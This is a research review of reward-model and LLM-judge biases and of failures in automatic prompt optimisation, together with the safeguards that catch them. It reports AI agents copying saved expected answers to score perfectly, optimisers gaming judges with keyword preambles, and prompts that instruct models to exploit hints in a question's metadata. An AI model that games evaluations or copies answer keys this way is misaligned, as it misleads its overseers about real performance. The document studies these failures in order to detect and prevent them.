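Bold text can make an answer easier to read, so a preference for it is not always a mistake. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore compared reward models' preferences with people's. They made 100 pairs of answers for each of five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both versions in a pair were rewrites, which keeps other effects of rewriting from favouring one of them. Three people judged each pair.

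On average, four reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The disagreement rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, but only 12.6% for lists, which people chose about as often as the reward models did. LLM judges chose the flattering answer 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether length outweighs correctness when reward models score maths answers. It paired a wrong answer of about 184 words with a right answer of either about 171 words or, when padded, about 477. An older reward model did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but usually chose the right answer when that answer was padded. Several newer models were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the right one was padded. The newer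 models' developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

Fein and colleagues also found that expressing doubt lowers an answer's score. Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowered the accuracy of five reward models by an average of 22.6%. A template that asks the task model to admit uncertainty would therefore be at a disadvantage, even if the resulting answers were just as accurate.

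A developer can check for many of these features with simple counts. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. A developer could run the same counts on each template's answers to see whether the winning template's answers differ mainly in format.

### How a template can win on format alone

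Suppose that template A asks for a solution, and template B also asks for headings and bullet points. Under A the task model is right 70% of the time, and under B 60%, independently. An answer scorer gives 1 to a right answer and 0 to a wrong one, plus a bonus for the formatting under B. If ties go either way at random, the results are:

| Formatting bonus | How often B's answer wins | Accuracy of the winning answers |
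|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 88% |
| 1.2 | 100% | 60% |

With a bonus of 0.5, B's answer wins whenever both answers are right or both are wrong, which happens 54% of the time. It also wins in the 18% of cases where it is the only right answer. If only A's answer is right, A still wins, so the bonus doesn't reduce the accuracy of a system that runs both templates on every question. But a developer who uses the win rate or the average score to choose one template for all questions would choose B and lose 10 points of accuracy. A bonus of 1.2 is larger than the reward for being right, so B's answer always wins and running both templates no longer helps.

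A template scorer trained on these comparisons would learn the same preference and apply it before the task model had answered.

Searching over new wordings makes the problem worse. Zhang and colleagues argue that changing an answer's format is usually easier than improving its content. An instruction to use headings can earn the formatting bonus on almost every question, while an instruction that improves reasoning may help on only a few. The template that benefits also depends on the reward model. Step-by-step instructions tend to make answers longer, so the older reward model tested by Fein and colleagues would probably favour those instructions, while several of the newer ones might penalise them.

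### Correcting scores after training

In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) correct reward model scores for answer length without retraining the model. They fit a smooth curve of the average score at each answer length, then subtract the curve's value from each answer's score. Correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor. The correction raised the average score of 33 reward models on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs, by 3.11 points.

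The method assumes that long and short answers are equally good on average. This is a poor assumption when templates change both length and accuracy, as the step-by-step sentence tested by Kojima and colleagues can do. If short answers are right 40% of the time and long ones 80%, the curve also includes this difference in accuracy, and subtracting the curve removes the advantage a reasoning template gets from being more accurate.

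Using one curve for all questions can also leave a length bias among answers to the same question. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) applied the method to five reward models and used them for best-of-$n$. On AlpacaEval, a set of open questions, the average strength of the correlation between score and length across all answers fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same question, the four newer models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. On GSM8K, all five models favoured longer answers after the correction, and best-of-$n$ accuracy with one of them fell by 3.6 points. A developer choosing among templates for one question should therefore measure the correlation within questions.

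Fein and colleagues instead change the reward model's internal state. They average the states separately for padded correct answers and concise correct answers, and treat the difference between the averages as the direction that represents length. They remove each state's component in that direction before the model computes a score. With 64 answers to each GSM8K question, this cut the average strength of the correlation within questions from 0.076 to 0.007. Accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so length had probably caused few of the wrong choices. The same approach worked poorly for flattery, because it could not reduce agreement with a user's wrong suggestion without side effects such as less agreement with correct suggestions.

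Correcting one bias can also make another worse. Lamparth and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model, with a penalty for every token in its answers. At the highest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. Expressions of doubt take up tokens and tend to lower the reward, so the penalty strengthened the incentive to leave them out. This experiment changed the model's weights, but a search over templates with a length penalty could similarly select an instruction to answer briefly and without caveats.

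Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can rule out such a shift, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. Their proof pairs one corrected reward model with four starting models. The test results are identical in all four cases, but optimisation improves the answers in some and makes them worse in others. Since a new template also changes a model's typical answers, a reward model that passed its tests under one template may fail under another.

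They recommend checking the length, stated confidence and flattery of the answers that optimisation produces, as well as their correctness. None of the 30 earlier works they surveyed reported enough to show that a correction removed one bias without creating another.

### Adding counterexamples to the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the biases by training the reward model on new pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had a certain feature and rewrote the worse answer to add it. They then trained the model to prefer the unchanged better answer. On average, the rate of conflict with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

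Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection. In the new pairs, only the worse answer has the feature, so a reward model can learn to penalise the feature instead of ignoring it. A developer using such a model could then reject a template that asks for lists where readers would want them. Adding the feature to some of the better answers would make it a less reliable sign of a bad answer.

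### Combining several scorers

Averaging the scores of several reward models or judges helps if they make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, study what happens when they share some. Suppose there are $J$ scorers, whose errors all have the same variance and an average correlation of $\rho$. Averaging them reduces the variance as much as averaging

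$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent scorers would. In one of their tests, four reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) finds that nine LLM judges were worth 2.18, with an average correlation of 0.39. More judges with the same correlation could never be worth more than $1/0.39$, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, about 51 in 1,000. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one.

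Averaging does not remove an error that all the scorers share. If every scorer adds 0.5 to answers with bold text, so does their average, and a template that asks for bold text keeps its whole bonus. The scores may also agree closely, which makes the choice look more certain than it is. Afrin and Shihab prove that no one can detect a shared error from the scores alone, because the scores would be the same if answers with bold text really were better by 0.5.

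Finding a shared error therefore requires an outside measure of quality, such as an answer key. For open-ended questions, a good substitute for an answer key may be hard to find. Afrin and Shihab tried two models from different families as outside measures. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

On GSM8K, the choices were also checked against the correct answers. Five scorers rated a very small language model's answers to 120 problems, with 32 answers per problem. Perfect choices would have been correct on 36.7% of the problems. The best single scorer, selected using other problems, chose a correct answer on 7.5%, and a simple average of all five scores did so on 10.0%. More elaborate ways of combining the scores reached between 9.2% and 10.8%, with no clear advantage over the simple average.

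Using five scorers instead of one raised accuracy by 2.8 points over all possible groups of scorers, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Averaging also clearly reduced how much the winning scores overstated quality. Even with all five scorers, the system missed nearly three-quarters of the problems for which a right answer was available.

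## Reports from working systems and audits of optimised prompts

Many working systems revise prompts in a loop. A language model, the optimiser, rewrites a prompt, a judge scores the results, and the system keeps the new version if its score is higher. Each round starts from the highest-scoring prompt so far, so a scoring error can affect every later version. Developers of these systems have reported prompts that scored well for bad reasons, and the checks they added afterwards.

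### Two prompts that won for the wrong reasons

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of automatic prompt revision on ten suites of test cases. Nine suites cover contract review and compliance, and one covers code quality.

In the compliance suites, an agent reads a contract clause, decides whether it breaks a policy, quotes the offending text and explains the decision. An LLM judge passes the explanation if it means the same as a human reviewer's. The judge gave too much weight to certain standard terms, and the optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding defects did not change.

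The judge had also marked correct explanations as failures because they lacked a standard phrase, so 23.1% was probably too low, and part of the rise may have corrected for this. It is also unclear which cases the percentages cover. With numbers this small, both percentages can come from the same set of cases only if it has 65, but the largest compliance suite has 19. Wahi may have pooled several suites or scored different cases each time.

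The other prompt instructed an LLM judge to rate codebases from 1 to 5 on qualities such as robustness. The optimiser rewrote this prompt to bring the ratings closer to those of human experts. One revision replaced the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. Without the rubric, the judge returned free-form prose, and the program that collected the ratings could not find any in it. Instead of reporting an error, the program filled in a 3 for every quality. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the prompt.

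Rating every codebase 3 can have a lower average error than rating each on its merits if the experts' scores cluster near the middle and the judge is too generous. Suppose experts rate four codebases 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the judge rates them 3, 4, 4 and 5. The judge is off by 1 every time but ranks the codebases in the same order as the experts. Giving all four a 3 halves the average error to 0.5 but no longer distinguishes the best from the worst. Wahi writes that only a human audit caught the mistake, but also counts the incident among 13 revisions that automatic checks rejected or reversed.

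Faulty reference answers also misled the optimiser. A bug had labelled a contract compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the omission, the judge marked this as wrong, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt. In other runs, agents with file access found saved results containing the expected answers and copied them. They scored 100% on 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% without file access.

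All of this comes from one author's account of internal systems, which outsiders cannot rerun. Most suites have fewer than 20 cases, each pass rate comes from a single run, and all the models belong to one family. Engineers scored only 15 of the 54 codebases, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. Wahi noted the failures while pursuing other goals, so their number cannot be used to estimate how common they are. The judges were prompted LLMs rather than trained reward models, which might fail in different ways.

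### Prompt hacking in PrefPO

PrefPO starts with a pool of two prompts. In each of 15 rounds, Singhal and colleagues draw two prompts at random, have GPT-4o answer with each, and show the answers to GPT-5 with a list of criteria. GPT-5 picks a winner, explains what the other answer lacked, and uses that explanation to rewrite the losing prompt. The new version joins the pool without replacing any earlier prompt, even if the rewrite is worse.

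GPT-5 compares the answers without seeing the prompts. Otherwise it might favour a prompt that contains promises of careful work, even if the answers were no better. Hiding the prompts does not help if the answers themselves appeal to the judge's biases, as the preamble did in Wahi's compliance suites.

Singhal and colleagues tested PrefPO on 148 requests with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences. GPT-4o had failed each request at least once in 20 tries. The optimiser rewrites the request itself, and can raise the chance of passing by adding restrictions beyond the criteria. Singhal and colleagues call this *prompt hacking*. In one example, "at least 50" sentences became "exactly 65". Restrictions on content don't count as prompt hacking, and neither do bans that follow from a criterion. If the letter c is forbidden, the prompt may also forbid the word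 "cat".

GPT-4.1 checked each prompt for hacking three times, and the majority verdict was final. The baseline was TextGrad, an optimiser that repeatedly revises a single prompt using a model's critiques. PrefPO-Minimal is a version of PrefPO that tells the optimiser to change as little as possible.

| | Prompts flagged as hacking | Requests passed in all 20 runs | Average prompt length, relative to the original |
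|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 12.8% | – | 1 |
| PrefPO-Minimal | 31% | 75.7% | 2.2 |
| PrefPO | 37.2% | 82.4% | 4.7 |
| TextGrad | 85.8% | 84.5% | 14.7 |

An LLM judge produced the flags. For each method, it gave the same verdict all three times on 83 to 91% of prompts, but a judge can repeat a mistake. It flagged one of the original requests for asking for an answer in English. TextGrad's prompts were also about three times as long as PrefPO's, which may explain part of the gap because the judge had more lines to flag.

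Sixteen researchers and engineers at Distyl AI, the company that developed PrefPO, rated prompts for ten of the requests on readability, level of detail and ease of maintenance, but not on hacking. They gave PrefPO's prompts 3.53 out of 6 and TextGrad's 2.60, but agreed poorly with one another.

Some flagged prompts are reasonable. Aiming for 280 words when the limit is 300 leaves a sensible margin, but a user who asked for at least 50 sentences may not want exactly 65 every time. Singhal and colleagues argue that such restrictions make answers worse in ways the tests don't detect, but they did not measure this.

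### Exploits in plain language

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) measured the harm directly by building three tasks with a deliberately flawed reward and scoring the results separately with a true reward. In one task, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint at a wrong answer, and the model earned the reward on those questions only by giving that answer. Another task rewarded agreement with users' delusions, but only for users who trusted AI. In the third, the model had to build a chain of words and criticise its own links, although the criticism could lead the grader to mark them invalid.

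Researchers used GEPA to revise the system prompt of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. The flawed reward generally rose and the true reward fell. Most prompts that caused frequent cheating described the trick openly, for instance by telling the model to use the answer in the question's metadata. When another model deleted those lines, the flawed reward fell, the true reward rose and the model cheated less. Two people labelled 120 items each to check the LLM judges that detected cheating and descriptions of it. The judges agreed with them 88% of the time, close to the 93% agreement between the two people.

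Reading a winning prompt is therefore a quick check that would probably have exposed both the preamble and the missing rubric in Wahi's cases. It may work less well in ordinary use, because Biddulph and Carroll had asked the optimiser to look for exploits in most of these runs, and they told the prompt-cleaning model which exploit to remove. A prompt also might not mention a fault that the task model already has. In an early version of the word task, the model rarely criticised itself under any prompt, so an instruction against self-criticism would have made little difference.

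### What each safeguard can catch

Testing a prompt on cases the optimiser never saw can show that it fits only its training cases. Wang and Meyerzon (2026), in *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy*, report this problem at Dropbox, where an LLM judge rates search results from 1 to 5. The optimiser copied usernames and phrases from the training examples into the judge's prompt, which improved scores on those examples but not on others. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), adding maths tips to a prompt raised training accuracy on competition problems from 60% to 66.7%, but validation accuracy was 50.2%, below the original prompt's 51.1%.

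A small test set may detect only large effects. On Wahi's largest suite, one round of optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi thinks the similarity is unlikely to be a coincidence, but the held-out gain amounts to two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite could change the result by one case.

The final test also needs fresh runs. PrefPO selects the first prompt that passes 20 out of 20 trials. A prompt that works 95% of the time has a 36% chance of passing all 20, so among five such prompts, there is an 89% chance that at least one will look perfect.

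Held-out cases don't expose a judge's bias if the same judge scores them, because a preamble full of terms it overrates will raise scores on new cases too. Detecting the problem requires a second measure that isn't used for selection, such as precision in finding defects in Wahi's compliance suites. Adding more LLM judges may not be enough, since they often share the same biases.

Jumani and Meyerzon (2026), in *How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses*, describe a loop in which Dropbox adjusted LLM judges to agree with human labels, then used the judges to revise a chat agent's system prompt. Dropbox compared each candidate prompt with the current one on the same past conversations and tested whether the difference was statistically significant. After launch, incomplete answers fell by 26%. Average answer length also fell, by 9.8%, so a judge's preference for long answers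 is unlikely to explain the improvement. But Jumani and Meyerzon do not say whether the judges that guided the revisions also counted the incomplete answers. If they did, the 26% drop would not be an independent check on the new prompt.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends LLM judges for spotting regressions and choosing cases to review, but advises developers to check the judges' scores against human labels before making claims about quality. Human reviewers also make mistakes, and in the system described in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026), auditors grade them as well as the LLM judge.

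Mechanical checks are fixed rules that a program applies to a prompt or its output. Wahi's system rejects a revision that breaks the output format or includes an instruction to use tools, even if an LLM reviewer approves it. Such checks take almost no compute. In one round on 100 cases, the models used about 15,000 tokens to diagnose failures, write a revision and review it, while running the tests took about 45 million. Wahi also plants a test case that the agent cannot pass honestly, so a perfect score shows that the agent has found the answer key.

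At Dropbox, the optimiser sometimes changed the rating scale from 1–5 to 1–3 or 1–4, which a simple rule can prevent. Wang and Meyerzon also count unreadable output as completely wrong, so a prompt cannot gain from it as Wahi's placeholder did. With one small model, 358 of 856 ratings were unreadable before optimisation and 9 were afterwards. Counting unreadable output as wrong can unfairly penalise a correct answer in an unexpected format, but rejecting a good prompt usually does less harm than adopting a broken one.

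*Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026) describes a system for extracting data from hospital discharge notes that accepts a revised prompt only if the output keeps the same fields and permitted values. The final prompts are then frozen and tested once on held-out notes. The mechanical checks on the output would still miss a false value in the right format.

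Limits on edits keep a prompt from filling up with narrow rules. In *SelfOp* (2026), which optimises instructions for security agents, validation accuracy peaked at 50% in the sixth step and then fell to the low 40s. The optimiser kept adding guidance that repeated existing guidance, which diluted the instructions behind the early gains. A version that marked which lessons the instructions already covered, and restricted some edits to local changes, reached 62.5%. It also produced the longest instructions, so repetition seems to have done more harm than length. But tight limits can block useful changes. PrefPO-Minimal had the fewest flagged rewrites and the lowest pass rate.

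The optimiser's instructions also need to state the limits that are enforced. Wahi's shared instructions allowed four edits and three new examples per revision, but the mechanical check normally allowed only two edits and one new example. Two of the 13 rejected or reversed revisions had added too many examples.

Rollback, which means returning to the last good prompt when a revision lowers the score, accounted for six of those 13 cases. An LLM reviewer had approved all six revisions, including one that cut the pass rate on its suite from 88.9% to 33.3%. But rollback depends on the score, so it would have kept the prompt with the preamble.

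A judge that agrees with people at first may also stop agreeing as the cases change. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, simulated this with a stream of 500 turns from online-shopping chats, in which the typical human score changed abruptly after turn 214. One method repeatedly rewrote the judge's rubric. Compared with the original prompt, its median error was 58.0% lower just before the change, 12.1% higher immediately afterwards and 24.9% lower by the end of the stream. Revising whenever the average error over 20 recent ratings reached 0.4 gave a median error of 0.47 over the whole stream, compared with 0.53 for revising on a schedule. The simulation supplied a human score after every turn, but real feedback would be rarer and slower.

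### When the pool is fixed and small

When a developer chooses among six existing templates, no optimiser is writing new text to raise the score, so limits on edits are unnecessary. Selection can still favour a template for features the judge happens to reward, but it can pick a template without a rubric only if one was in the pool from the start. The developer can also read and test all six before using one.

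Errors in the labels are also easier to undo. Wahi's mislabelled contract might lead the developer to choose a template without the tax rules. The other templates would still contain them, so the developer could correct the label and choose again.

The scoring program should treat unreadable output as a failure, even when all the templates are well written. If unreadable output gets a middling score instead, a template that often produces it can beat one that gives readable but poor answers to hard questions.

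For its most important relevance judge, Dropbox lets the optimiser choose only which one-line rules to add to the existing prompt. The team wrote these rules from people's explanations of what the judge had misunderstood when its rating was far from a human's. One rule lowers the rating of documents more than a year old unless they are still clearly useful. Every line stays readable, but twenty rules can form more than a million combinations, so one could easily score highest by chance.

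The pool also stops being fixed if the developer keeps replacing losing templates with variations on the winners, as the Prompt Duel Optimizer does. This brings back the loop, so the developer again needs to limit edits and repeat the checks.

With per-query selection, the scorer's accuracy can also drift as the questions change, even if the templates stay the same. The developer can keep the best fixed template as a fallback and run it alongside the scorer's choice on a random sample of questions. If the fixed template does better, as judged by people or against an answer key, the developer can switch the scorer off.
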